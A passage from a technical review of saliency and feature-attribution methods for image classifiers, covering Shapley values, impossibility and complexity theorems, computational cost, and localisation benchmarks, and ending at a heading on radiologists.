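| Which regions are worth keeping to reproduce the features? | A and B |

Occlusion ranks C above A and B because when either A or B is hidden, the other can replace it. A preservation mask shows only one of the two, although they are equivalent. The objective favours neither, so the starting point of the search may determine which one the mask shows. Covert and colleagues warn about both effects for groups of correlated features.

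The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the players. Start with an empty picture and restore the regions one at a time in random order. A region's Shapley value is the average rise in the score at the moment it returns:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S))

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in S return before i. In the example, A adds 0.9 if it returns before B and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is 0.45. C always adds 0.05.

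The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the score that has four properties: the values add up to u(D) − u(∅), regions with identical effects get equal values, a region that never changes the score gets zero, and the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game. Covert and colleagues consider it the most complete summary for this reason, and SHAP, a widely used explanation method, is based on it. But A's Shapley value of 0.45 does not equal the effect of any single deletion. Hiding A lowers the score by 0 if B is visible and by 0.9 if B is already hidden.

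The RISE scores contain the same information, since subtracting D's 0.7 from each leaves 0.225, 0.225, 0.025 and 0, which are half the Shapley values. LIME gives the Shapley values here if it weights all 16 combinations equally and its linear model includes a constant. The linear model in the earlier two-dog example had no constant, so each dog received 2/3 instead of 1/2. In general, Shapley and Banzhaf values differ.

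The 16 scores do not determine the gradients, which depend on how the network responds to partly visible regions. Let a, b and c be the visible fractions of the first three regions, and suppose the score is 0.9 · min(1, a + b) + 0.05c. For the complete picture, the derivatives for A and B are zero, as with occlusion. Integrated gradients from an empty picture gives each of them 0.45, because their contribution to the score rises until both are half visible and then levels off.

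For feature matching, suppose the chosen layer has one feature per region, with strengths of 1 for A, 1 for B, 0.2 for C and 0 for D, and that hiding a region sets its feature to zero. The objective is the squared error plus 0.1 for each region kept. Dropping A or B would save 0.1 but add an error of 1, so the mask keeps both. Dropping C adds an error of only 0.04, and dropping D adds none, so the mask drops both. The result matches the smallest deletion, but for an unrelated reason. Feature matching keeps regions that the layer registers strongly, whether or not the score needs them. If D's feature also had a strength of 1, the mask would keep D too.

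The choice of method therefore depends on what a person wants to know. Occlusion is the right test of whether a classifier would still recognise a picture after someone crops out A, but it is a poor way to find every region that could support the prediction.

### Why finding the smallest region is hard

Listing all 16 combinations is enough to check the answers for four regions, but 50 regions have about 10^15 combinations. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) asked in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* whether a better search method could avoid checking them all.

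They study functions Φ that take d bits and return one bit. For an input x, a set S is δ-relevant if keeping its bits and replacing all the others with fair coin flips leaves the output unchanged with a probability of at least δ:

P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y_S = x_S) ≥ δ

A δ-relevant set is a sufficient region with a random fill. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether such a set of at most k bits exists is NP^PP-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as any in NP^PP, a class they describe as beyond conventional computing.

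The problem is difficult because there are exponentially many candidate sets, and checking one exactly means counting its outcomes over exponentially many replacements. Sampling largely removes the need to count. If the method only has to distinguish sets with probability at least δ from sets with probability below δ − γ, then 2 ln 3 / γ² random replacements, rounded up, give the right answer at least two thirds of the time. For γ = 0.1 that is 220 runs, regardless of how many bits the input has, and more runs make errors rarer.

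Finding a small set of relevant input variables remains hard. Keeping all d variables always works, but that set can be up to d times larger than necessary. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The theorem therefore rules out even guarantees only slightly better than keeping every variable, such as a factor of d^0.99.

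The proof uses SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of some variables makes a logical formula true. Wäldchen and colleagues build a function that returns 1 if the formula is true or if every bit in a long extra string is 1. The input is all ones, so the function returns 1. Each variable in the formula is the logical AND of many input bits. Keeping those bits sets the variable to 1, while randomising them almost certainly sets it to 0. A small set of kept bits can therefore express any setting of the variables. If a setting makes the formula true, a small sufficient set exists. If none does, the output depends on the extra string, and a sufficient set must keep nearly all of it. An algorithm that could even roughly estimate the size of the smallest sufficient set could therefore solve SAT.

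The result applies to neural networks in general because a ReLU network can reproduce any such function. It does not show that the search is hard for a particular photograph classifier. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis is worst-case, and that people regularly solve practical instances of problems that are hard in general. They also developed a heuristic for neural networks, which found small relevant sets better than widely used methods did in their tests.

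For masks, the theorem covers preserving the prediction with hard zeros and ones and a random fill. With a constant fill, one run is enough to check a mask, but finding a small one is still hard. If the input is all ones and the fill is zero, each mask corresponds to a setting of the variables, so the function can encode a similar puzzle. The theorem does not directly address smooth masks, which have far fewer possible shapes. It gives a reason to doubt claims that a region is minimal, because although gradient descent may find a small region, no known efficient method can guarantee for every network that a much smaller one does not exist. Shapley values are also hard to compute exactly in general, though efficient approximations exist in some cases.

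### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Shapley values and integrated gradients both add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that this attractive property can make them useless for some common questions. Their main theorem concerns attribution methods with two properties:

- A complete method, such as integrated gradients, gives attributions that add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is a single baseline input or is drawn from a distribution of them.
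- A linear method treats features separately when the model does. If f is a sum of functions of one feature each, the attribution for feature j depends only on that feature's function.

The user sees only the attribution and has to guess how the output changes, for example whether it rises or falls, when feature j moves a short distance from its current value.

A single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. For the model f(x) = x, completeness requires an attribution of f(1) − f(0) = 1. A second model rises from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at x = 1. Its attribution must also be 1. But near the input, increasing x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A rule that uses only the attribution cannot distinguish the two models. For inputs with many features, linearity allows the same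 construction for one feature at a time.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this failure is general. Suppose a rule uses a feature's attribution to predict whether the model's output rises or falls as the feature increases. If the rule is correct with probability at least s for every model whose output rises, it is correct with probability at most 1 − s for some model whose output falls. A suitably weighted coin toss does equally well in the worst case. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature has no effect. The theorem extends to groups of features.

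The theorem requires that some of the baseline lie outside the interval in question and that the set of possible models include simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks normally meet the second condition. If the set contains only linear functions, the theorem does not apply, and most attribution methods give the right answer.

The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that real networks often behave no better. For the models f(x) = ax^n − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, x = 1 and a baseline average of x^n between 1/2 and 1, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope in 25 to 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether they could detect if the output was sensitive to the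 feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but on the three image datasets every method was comparable to guessing.

The image experiment treated each pixel as a feature and changed it by up to 10% of its range. People reading a heatmap usually care about larger regions and larger changes, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the effects of removing an object than about those of adjusting a pixel.

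Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can perfectly detect local sensitivity if the changes are small enough. Reading the gradient as a map of evidence is a different use, and the linear-classifier objection described earlier still applies to it.

The theorem also does not cover single-region occlusion, whose scores in the four-region example add up to 0.05 instead of 0.95. RISE scores and mask values do not add up to the required difference either, so it does not cover them. But a method is not guaranteed to be reliable just because the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues write that Fong and Vedaldi's masks and RISE are among the methods that do better in practice on many tasks, but that nobody has established mathematically when such methods are reliable.

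They propose a more direct approach: decide on the question, then run the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. To test for sensitivity, change the feature at random n times and report an effect if any change moves the output by more than ε. In their formal version, an insensitive model never triggers a false alarm, and the probability of detecting a sensitive one is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

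where δ is the largest change to the feature and L limits how fast the output can vary. The limit matters because it prevents the effect from hiding in an arbitrarily narrow range of values. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs detect the effect with a probability of about 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together: for a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000. Occlusion and masks also query the model directly, but each result answers only for the regions and the fill that the method tried.

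In their survey, Sarpong and Commey say the theorem shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a narrower result, which concerns complete and linear methods and specific questions about a model's behaviour.

The earlier theorem relies on a rich set of models, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even for extremely simple functions, given a single group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features. The four-region example suggests why groups help. A and B contribute 0.9 to the score whether A, B or both are visible, so no two separate numbers can add up correctly in all three cases. A single number for the pair can represent the 0.9 drop from hiding both.

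*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when several different models fit the data about equally well. Suppose wheels and headlights always appear together in the training photographs, and one network relies on wheels while an equally accurate one relies on headlights. A faithful ranking changes from one network to the other, so a ranking that stays the same must either misdescribe one of them or leave the two features unranked. The proof takes four lines and has been checked in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. The result applies to explanations meant to hold across retrained networks, and a mask can still be faithful to the particular network that produced it.

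### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation maps hardly change with the class. They prove that for a simple random network the map is approximately the input image.

The network has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, followed by a layer that computes the logits. All its weights are random, so it has learned nothing about any class. For each patch of the picture, guided backpropagation builds the map by adding up the filters that responded to the patch, each multiplied by a positive weight. Filters respond when they point roughly in the same direction as the patch, so their weighted sum does too.

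Suppose a patch has two pixels, (1, 0), and a network applies four filters to it: (0.5, 1), (0.5, −1), (−0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1). The dot product with the patch is positive only for (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). If both have a weight of 1, they add up to (1, 0), which is the patch. The ordinary gradient also keeps negative weights. With weights of 1 and −1, it gives (0, 2), which does not resemble the patch.

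With enough filters, guided backpropagation recovers every patch, and together the patches reproduce the input image whichever class the user selects. The plain gradient becomes random noise, which accurately reflects the network's random weights. Recovery is easy with small filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. They extend the argument to deeper random networks. It also applies to Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network if the classifier uses max pooling, but recovery is never perfect in that case, which may explain the odd textures in its maps.

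The proof does not directly apply to trained networks, whose weights are not independent random numbers. Trained filters cover only some of the possible patches, so a patch that activates none of them disappears from the map. The map is then a partial copy of the picture, and the missing background can make the method seem to have singled out the object. Nie and colleagues found that, in a trained VGG-16 network, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map of a tabby cat for the top class and for randomly chosen classes, while the plain gradient changed greatly.

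The theorem does not apply to integrated gradients, Grad-CAM or masks learned by optimisation, because none of them discards negative signals at every ReLU. The problem does affect Guided Grad-CAM, which gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation. In a photo of a cat, Grad-CAM may correctly place the evidence on the cat, but the sharp whiskers and stripes in the combined picture could appear even if the network never used them.

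## What the methods cost and how finely they resolve the input

A method that suits the question may still be too slow to run on every prediction someone wants to explain, or too coarse to show the detail they need.

### Passes per explanation

Counting a method's forward passes (runs of the network) and backward passes (which compute derivatives) gives a measure of cost that doesn't depend on the computer. For occlusion, the count follows from the geometry. If the photograph is W pixels wide, the square s pixels and the stride t pixels, the square has

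((W − s) / t + 1)²

positions. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel square with a stride of 8 has 25 × 25 = 625 positions. A stride of 4 raises the number to 2,401, and a stride of 1 to 37,249.

The table gives counts for typical settings. It leaves out the single run on the complete input that several methods also need.

| Method | Settings | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
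| Gradient map | none | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | derivatives stop at a late layer | 1 | 1 (partial) |
| SmoothGrad | 50 noisy copies | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients | 50 points on the path | 50 | 50 |
| Occlusion | 32-pixel square, stride 8 | 625 | 0 |
| LIME | 5,000 samples | 5,000 | 0 |
| RISE | one pass per mask | thousands | 0 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 300 steps | 300 | 300 |
| Extremal perturbation | 1,600 steps for each of six areas | 9,600 | 9,600 |
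| Du and colleagues' mask | 10 steps on one picture, then 70 on two | 150 | 150 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking network | after training | 1, through the masking network | 0 |
| Mishra and colleagues' decoder | after training | 1 through the detector, 1 through the decoder | 0 |

The second stage of Du and colleagues' method needs two forward and two backward passes per step, but the method's total is half that of Fong and Vedaldi's, partly because the search adjusts only 512 weights.

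Fong and Vedaldi compare their 300 steps with LIME's 5,000 samples and conclude that LIME takes much longer. But each of their steps includes a backward pass as well as a forward pass. *There is More to Attention* (2025), a study of vision transformers, estimates that a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. At that ratio, 300 steps take as much computation as 900 forward passes, which is less than a fifth of LIME's total but more than the 625 for occlusion. The ratio may be too high for explanations, because a backward pass in training also computes derivatives for the weights, which an explanation doesn't need.

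Passes that do not depend on each other can run at the same time. A graphics processor (GPU) can process many occluded copies of a photograph in one batch, whereas each step of a mask search has to wait for the previous one. Gradient methods differ in the same way. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), ordinary integrated gradients took 1.586 milliseconds per point, while guided integrated gradients, a variant that computes each point from the one before, took about 20 times as long.

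### How many samples SoundLIME needs

In a 2017 experiment with 80 excerpts, SoundLIME's explanations became stable at about 5,000 samples. In 2020, using a retrained detector and a larger set of excerpts, Mishra and colleagues found that the explanations needed 50,000 or more samples to become stable. They got the same result on a second music collection, with 500 excerpts, and used 70,000 samples in their later comparisons. A sample count that worked for one detector and dataset may therefore be too low for another.

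The ten segments in the 2020 study have only 1,024 combinations, but each added segment doubles that number. Twenty segments have more than a million, which makes sampling the only practical choice. Finer segments therefore either require more computation or make the explanation less stable.

### Measured times

In 2018, Du and colleagues timed their method on a GPU, explaining one photograph at a time. Each photograph took 8.04 seconds for VGG-19, 6.43 for ResNet-18 and 4.82 for AlexNet. They attribute this order to the networks' complexity, but VGG-19 took only 1.25 times as long as ResNet-18 despite needing roughly ten times as much arithmetic per pass. Much of the time probably went into work other than running the network, such as building and enlarging the masks. Du and colleagues expect explaining several photographs in one batch to be much faster.

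More recent timings cover some of the same methods on newer networks. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reports average times over ten photographs on an RTX 3090, a GPU released in 2020. Its own method, a feature-inversion mask, adjusts a smooth outline until the region inside reproduces the network's summary vector for the photograph and the rest of the picture does not. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports times for 13 methods on 1,000 photographs and eight networks, using a single NVIDIA GPU. *Learn to Rank* (2026) presents a method that learns to rank the parts of a picture by importance. The table gives seconds per explanation.

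| Method | Karimzadeh and colleagues, November 2025 | *Learn to Rank*, April 2026 | Nishankar and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | – | – | 0.032 |
| SmoothGrad | – | – | 0.021 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 (Grad-CAM++, a variant) | 0.010 | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.480 |
| Learned ranking | – | 0.016 | – |
| RISE | – | – | 0.670 |
| LIME | – | – | 1.488 |
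| Extremal perturbation mask | 6.08 | – | – |
| Contour mask | 8.6 | – | – |
| Occlusion | – | – | 11.0 |

Gradient methods took less than half a second in all three studies, while the two mask searches took several seconds. The contour mask needed about 1,000 steps at 8.6 milliseconds each, and each step involved two masked pictures. At that speed, the 80 steps of Du and colleagues' method would take about 0.7 seconds. This estimate is rough because the networks and the work per step differ.

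Smaller differences in the table mean little. SmoothGrad was faster than the plain gradient there, even though it averages several gradient maps and so must take at least as much computation as one. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* left SmoothGrad out of its timing comparison because the repeated passes made it extremely slow. Grad-CAM's times also vary. In *FAME* (2026), a study of face recognition, it took 366 seconds for 700 pairs of faces, or about half a second per pair.

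The running time of occlusion depends even more on its settings. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, occlusion took 23 times as long as integrated gradients. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports 238 seconds for occlusion and 0.007 for integrated gradients on ResNet-18, a ratio of about 34,000. Changing the stride from 8 pixels to 1 would make occlusion take 60 times as long, and running the occluded copies one at a time instead of in batches could make it much slower still. Reported times for occlusion are therefore hard to interpret without the square size, stride and batch size.

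The order can also reverse on other kinds of data. *LiteInception* (2026), which is about diagnosing aircraft faults, ranks integrated gradients as needing more computation than occlusion. One likely reason is that an occlusion window has far fewer positions along a time series than across a photograph.

### When training pays off

Mishra and colleagues trained their decoder on about 100,000 feature vectors for 30 epochs in batches of 32, or about 94,000 weight updates. Once it is trained, they expect inversion in "near real time" and say their method is significantly faster than SoundLIME, but they give no times in seconds.

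By a rough calculation, training a decoder makes sense for a large archive but not for a few puzzling predictions. The decoder processed 3 million examples in training, each with a forward and a backward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, and a pass through the decoder takes about as much as one through the detector, training is equivalent to 9 million forward passes. SoundLIME would use that many to explain 180 excerpts with 50,000 samples each, or almost 9,000 excerpts if it ran each of the 1,024 combinations once per excerpt.

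### What a user needs access to

Occlusion, LIME, SoundLIME and RISE need only the class score, so they also work on a classifier that runs on someone else's server. Du and colleagues call methods that treat the model as a black box "model-agnostic". Fong and Vedaldi use the same word for their mask because it needs neither intermediate layers nor changes to the network, but their search still uses derivatives. A user who sees only the scores could estimate these derivatives by slightly changing each value of a 28-by-28 mask in turn and rerunning the network after each change. This would take 785 forward passes per step, or 235,500 for the whole search.

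| Method | Access needed | Smallest unit with its own value |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | class score | square of, say, 32 pixels |
| LIME | class score | superpixel |
| RISE | class score | soft-edged cell about 32 pixels wide |
| SoundLIME | class score | segment, such as a tenth of the excerpt |
| Gradient map, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | derivatives | one pixel |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | derivatives | cell about 8 pixels wide (28 by 28 grid) |
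| Grad-CAM | a late layer and its derivatives | cell 16 or 32 pixels wide (14 by 14 or 7 by 7 grid) |
| Du and colleagues' mask | two late layers and derivatives | cell 16 pixels wide for VGG-19, 32 for ResNet-18, 37 for AlexNet |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking network | derivatives and labelled photographs, for training | cell 4 pixels wide |
| Mishra and colleagues' decoder | last hidden layer and training recordings | one spectrogram bin |

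The decoder also needs training recordings, a requirement the pass counts don't include. The recordings need no labels, but they should resemble those the user wants to explain. Mishra and colleagues trained their decoder on a single music collection and think it reconstructs songs from another collection less accurately.

Methods that use internal layers also need adapting to each type of network. For Grad-CAM on a standard vision transformer, Nishankar and colleagues used the patch vectors entering the last block. The final grid of patch vectors was unsuitable because the classifier uses only the separate summary vector from the final output, so the derivatives for the patches are all zero. Their benchmark also included attention rollout, which traces how attention passes information between patches. It worked on only one of the eight networks.

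### Why enlarging a coarse map adds no detail

Most coarse maps reach the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between known values with weighted averages. Along a line between two cell centres with values a and b, a pixel at fraction q of the distance gets

(1 − q)a + qb

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, a pixel a quarter of the way from a to b gets 0.35, whether it shows a whisker or the wall behind it. In two dimensions, each pixel's value is a weighted average of four cells. A map enlarged from a 7 by 7 grid has 50,176 pixels, but the grid's 49 numbers determine all their values. Any two photographs with the same 49 numbers therefore get the same map, even if their details differ.

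Nishankar and colleagues show this effect in Grad-CAM maps for three transformers whose last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells. The maps contain square blocks whose edges match the cell boundaries after enlargement by a factor of 32. Two of the networks have no shifted windows and show the same pattern as the third, Swin, or a stronger one, so Swin's processing of the picture in windows does not by itself explain the blocks.

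The grid size is only an upper limit on the detail, because a cell in a late layer usually responds to an area much larger than its own 32 pixels. The strength of the features varied much less across the grid in EfficientViT, whose attention lets every position draw on the whole picture, than in Swin. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin. Both networks have a 7 by 7 grid, but EfficientViT's contains less information about position.

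Spectrogram masks can also look finer than they are. A SoundLIME segment covering a tenth of a 1.6-second excerpt contains 920 bins, all with the same score. Mishra and colleagues' mask keeps or removes each of the excerpt's 9,200 bins, and one bin lasts about 14 milliseconds. However, the decoder calculates the whole mask from 64 activations, so the bins can't vary independently.

A sharp edge doesn't require fine resolution either. Karimzadeh and colleagues describe the outline of their mask by its distance from a centre point in each direction θ, essentially

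r(θ) = r₀ + Σ_k (a_k cos kθ + b_k sin kθ)

With five values of k, the contour takes 13 numbers, including two for the position of its centre. The outline is crisp, but a straight line from the centre to any point inside must stay within the contour. A single contour therefore cannot leave a hole or follow a deeply curved object, and it may include pixels that have no effect on the prediction.

### Why fine maps can be noisier

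Averaging reduces noise, and a fine map averages over fewer pixels. Suppose each pixel's score contains independent random noise with standard deviation σ. The average over n pixels then has noise with standard deviation σ/√n, so averaging over a cell of 32 by 32 pixels (n = 1,024) reduces the noise by a factor of 32. The noise in neighbouring pixels is rarely independent, so the real reduction is smaller, but this is one reason a Grad-CAM map looks smoother than a gradient map of the same photograph. Averaging also removes any real differences between pixels in the same cell.

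Fine masks are also more prone to the artefacts described earlier. They often produce broken-up regions, which Karimzadeh and colleagues attribute to the large number of independent values in the mask. Smoothing reduces this fragmentation but also blurs real detail.

Differences in resolution can also distort numerical comparisons. Nishankar and colleagues scored how concentrated each map was, with higher scores meaning that fewer pixels hold most of the total. LIME scored highest, between 0.76 and 0.90. They warn against reading this as a sign of quality, because a coarse method can appear more selective just by giving whole blocks of pixels the same value.

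## Tests against objects marked by people

A map that is detailed and quick to compute can still mark the wrong place. The most common check compares the map with a box or outline that a person drew around the object. One version of this test compares areas, and another uses only the highest point in the map.

### Box localisation

The area test uses the validation photographs of ImageNet, which come with hand-drawn boxes around the labelled object. It has four steps.

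1. Compute the map for the correct label.
2. Keep the pixels whose values exceed α times the map's mean.
3. Draw the tightest rectangle around those pixels.
4. Divide the area that this rectangle shares with the person's box by the area that the two cover together.

The result of the division is the intersection over union (IoU), and the map passes if the IoU exceeds 0.5. Suppose the two boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. They share two thirds of a box and together cover four thirds, so the IoU is exactly 0.5 and the map fails.

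The table combines results from Du and colleagues, Fong and Vedaldi and Dabkowski and Gal. Lower errors are better.

| Method | Classifier | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking network | GoogLeNet | 36.9% |
| Du and colleagues' mask | VGG-19 | 38.2% |
| Gradient map | GoogLeNet | 41.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | GoogLeNet | 42.0% |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | GoogLeNet | 43.2% |
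| Fixed box in the centre | none | 46.3% |
| Grad-CAM | GoogLeNet | 47.5% |
| Occlusion | GoogLeNet | 48.6% |
| Box around the whole photograph | none | 59.7% |

Du and colleagues measured only their own method's error and copied the figures for the other methods. They credit all the copied figures to Fong and Vedaldi, but the 36.9% comes from Dabkowski and Gal. More importantly, the copied figures are for GoogLeNet, while Du and colleagues used VGG-19. The choice of classifier can matter almost as much as the choice of method. Dabkowski and Gal's error ranged from 36.7% for ResNet-50 to 39.8% for AlexNet, a difference of 3.1 points, while Du and colleagues beat the gradient map by 3.5 points. Part of their lead may therefore come from using VGG-19, or the lead may have been larger on GoogLeNet.

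The rule for choosing pixels also affects how the methods rank. When Fong and Vedaldi set the cutoff relative to the map's mean, the gradient map had a lower error than their mask (41.7% against 43.2%). When they used a fixed fraction of the map's range, the mask had the lower error (44.0% against 46.0%).

Du and colleagues give their own best α as 1.1 in one table and 1.5 elsewhere, with the same error of 38.2%. They searched in steps of 0.5, which would land on 1.5 but not 1.1, so 1.1 is probably a misprint.

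Their choice of layer made a much larger difference. The error was 38.2% when they built the mask from the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, 43.7% with the pooling layer after it, 49.2% with the convolutional layer just before it, and 54.0% with an earlier pooling layer. The two convolutional layers have the same number of channels and the same 14 by 14 grid, yet their errors differ by 11 points. Du and colleagues' explanation is that deeper layers respond more specifically to classes, while pooling loses some information about position. Anyone who applies the method to a new network has to find a good layer first, and without boxes they can't use localisation error to choose it.

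The fixed central box covers half the photograph whatever its contents, but it passes 53.7% of the time, more often than Grad-CAM or occlusion. This is because ImageNet objects tend to be large and central. A box around the whole photograph passes only if the box drawn by a person fills more than half of it, which happened in 40.3% of cases. When Du and colleagues set α to 0, their mask passed in 49.9% of cases, which they took as a sign that the method suppresses the background efficiently. That pass rate is higher than the whole-photograph box's but lower than the fixed central box's.

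Dabkowski and Gal cite an error of 34.3% for a VGG network trained with boxes, only about 12 points lower than the error of a method that ignores the photograph.

The test also penalises a method when it marks only a small part of the object, even if the network relies on just that part. If a network recognises a dog by its head, and the head fills a quarter of the dog's box, a perfect box around the head has an IoU of 0.25 and counts as an error. For this reason, Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their deletion mask to be particularly competitive.

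The protocol computes the map for the correct label even when the classifier chose another one. VGG-19's top label was wrong for 27.62% of the ImageNet photographs. If Du and colleagues followed this part of the protocol, more than a quarter of their masks were for a class the network had not predicted.

### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced a test that doesn't require the map to cover the whole object. The tester names a class that is present in the photograph and takes the highest point in the map for that class. It is a hit if it lies on any object of the class, and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for each class is

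hits / (hits + misses)

and the final score is the average over all classes. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object so that coarse maps would not be at a disadvantage. They also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the objects of the named class cover less than a quarter of the photograph and at least one other class is present.

The table gives accuracies in per cent, so higher is better. VOC07 has 4,952 test photographs and 20 classes. COCO is larger, with more crowded scenes and 80 classes. The second to fourth columns of results come from Fong and colleagues, and the last comes from Fong and Vedaldi.

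| Method | VOC07, VGG-19 (Du and colleagues) | VOC07, VGG16 | VOC07 difficult, VGG16 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the photograph | 48.3 | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 27.9 |
| Gradient map | 53.1 | 76.3 | 56.9 | 37.7 | 36.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | – | 75.9 | 53.0 | 39.1 | 32.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 55.0 | 86.6 | 74.0 | 54.2 | 41.1 |
| Occlusion | – | – | – | – | 44.5 |
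| RISE | – | 86.9 | 75.1 | 50.8 | – |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | – | – | – | – | 37.5 |
| Extremal perturbations | – | 88.0 | 76.1 | 51.5 | – |
| Du and colleagues' mask | 54.7 | – | – | – | – |

In Du and colleagues' experiment, always pointing at the centre of the image found the object 48.3% of the time. Their mask beat this baseline by 6.4 percentage points and Grad-CAM beat it by 6.7. Du and colleagues fairly call the performance comparable, since the difference is too small to rank the two methods, but both still missed the object in about 45% of cases.

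Du and colleagues' scores also can't be compared with the other VOC07 results. The centre of a photograph doesn't depend on the classifier, so the centre baseline should score about the same in every study that uses the same photographs. It scored 69.5% in Zhang and colleagues' study and 69.6% in Fong and colleagues', but 48.3% in Du and colleagues', so Du and colleagues must have scored the test differently. They don't mention allowing a margin around the objects, which may explain some of the gap. Grad-CAM beat the centre by 17 points under Fong and colleagues' scoring, compared with 6.7 under Du and colleagues'.

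Always choosing the centre of the image is a much weaker baseline in crowded scenes. On the difficult VOC07 photographs its accuracy fell to 42.4%, while extremal perturbations still reached 76.1%. These results are better evidence that a method can find a particular object, but the ranking of methods changes with the dataset and the network. Extremal perturbations beat Grad-CAM on VOC07 with VGG16 but lost to it on COCO, and on VOC07 when Fong and colleagues switched to ResNet-50 (88.9% against 90.4%).

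Researchers also choose how to prepare the maps for the test. The masks from extremal perturbations are nearly binary and have no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum. Zhang and colleagues improved the scores of the gradient maps by blurring them slightly.

A method can do well in one test and badly in the other. In the box test, occlusion did worse than the fixed box, but in the pointing game on COCO with GoogLeNet it beat the gradient map, Grad-CAM and Fong and Vedaldi's mask. The difference is larger for the contrastive version of excitation backpropagation, Zhang and colleagues' own method. Excitation backpropagation passes a signal back from the class score through positive weights only, and the contrastive version also subtracts the map for "not this class". With GoogLeNet, the contrastive version did best in the pointing game,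 but its error in the box test was 57.0%, almost as bad as boxing the whole photograph. The plain version's error was 38.7%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrastive map usually marks only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for pointing but not for drawing a box.

### An adversarial example with a truck

Du and colleagues also tested their method on a photograph that VGG-19 labelled "trailer truck" with 95.8% confidence. They altered it with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classification error:

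x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here L is the error for the true label and ε is a small step size. A person can't see the difference, but the network then classified the image as "container ship" with 48.0% confidence. The mask for "trailer truck" still marked the truck, and Du and colleagues conclude that their method is quite robust.

But Du and colleagues computed the mask for the network's old answer, not the new one. Like the zebra mask described earlier, it shows only which region would support the chosen class. Explaining why the network answered "container ship" requires the mask for that class, which they do not show. That mask might also fall on the truck, because the altered pixels there may resemble a ship's cargo. The location would then be the same for both answers and would not explain the mistake.

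The example fits two explanations equally well: the method may be robust, since the truck has not moved and the network may still detect it, or the mask may mark the main object whatever the network decides. Other evidence makes the second explanation plausible. Du and colleagues used the first stage of their method, which ignores the class, to find the main objects in 5,000 photographs, and it did slightly better than two of the six methods designed for that task. A mask that starts from this stage therefore has a good chance of covering the object before the class score has any influence.

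Fong and Vedaldi ran a larger experiment, computing masks for whatever class the network now predicted. The masks for altered photographs looked abnormal, and a classifier trained on the masks told altered photographs from clean ones with 93.6% accuracy. When they applied the masks to 5,000 altered photographs, the network went back to its original answer in 40.64% of cases. These masks changed when the decision changed, as an explanation of the decision should. Du and colleagues gave only one example, which isn't enough to show whether their masks would do the same.

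### Radiologists as a human benchmark

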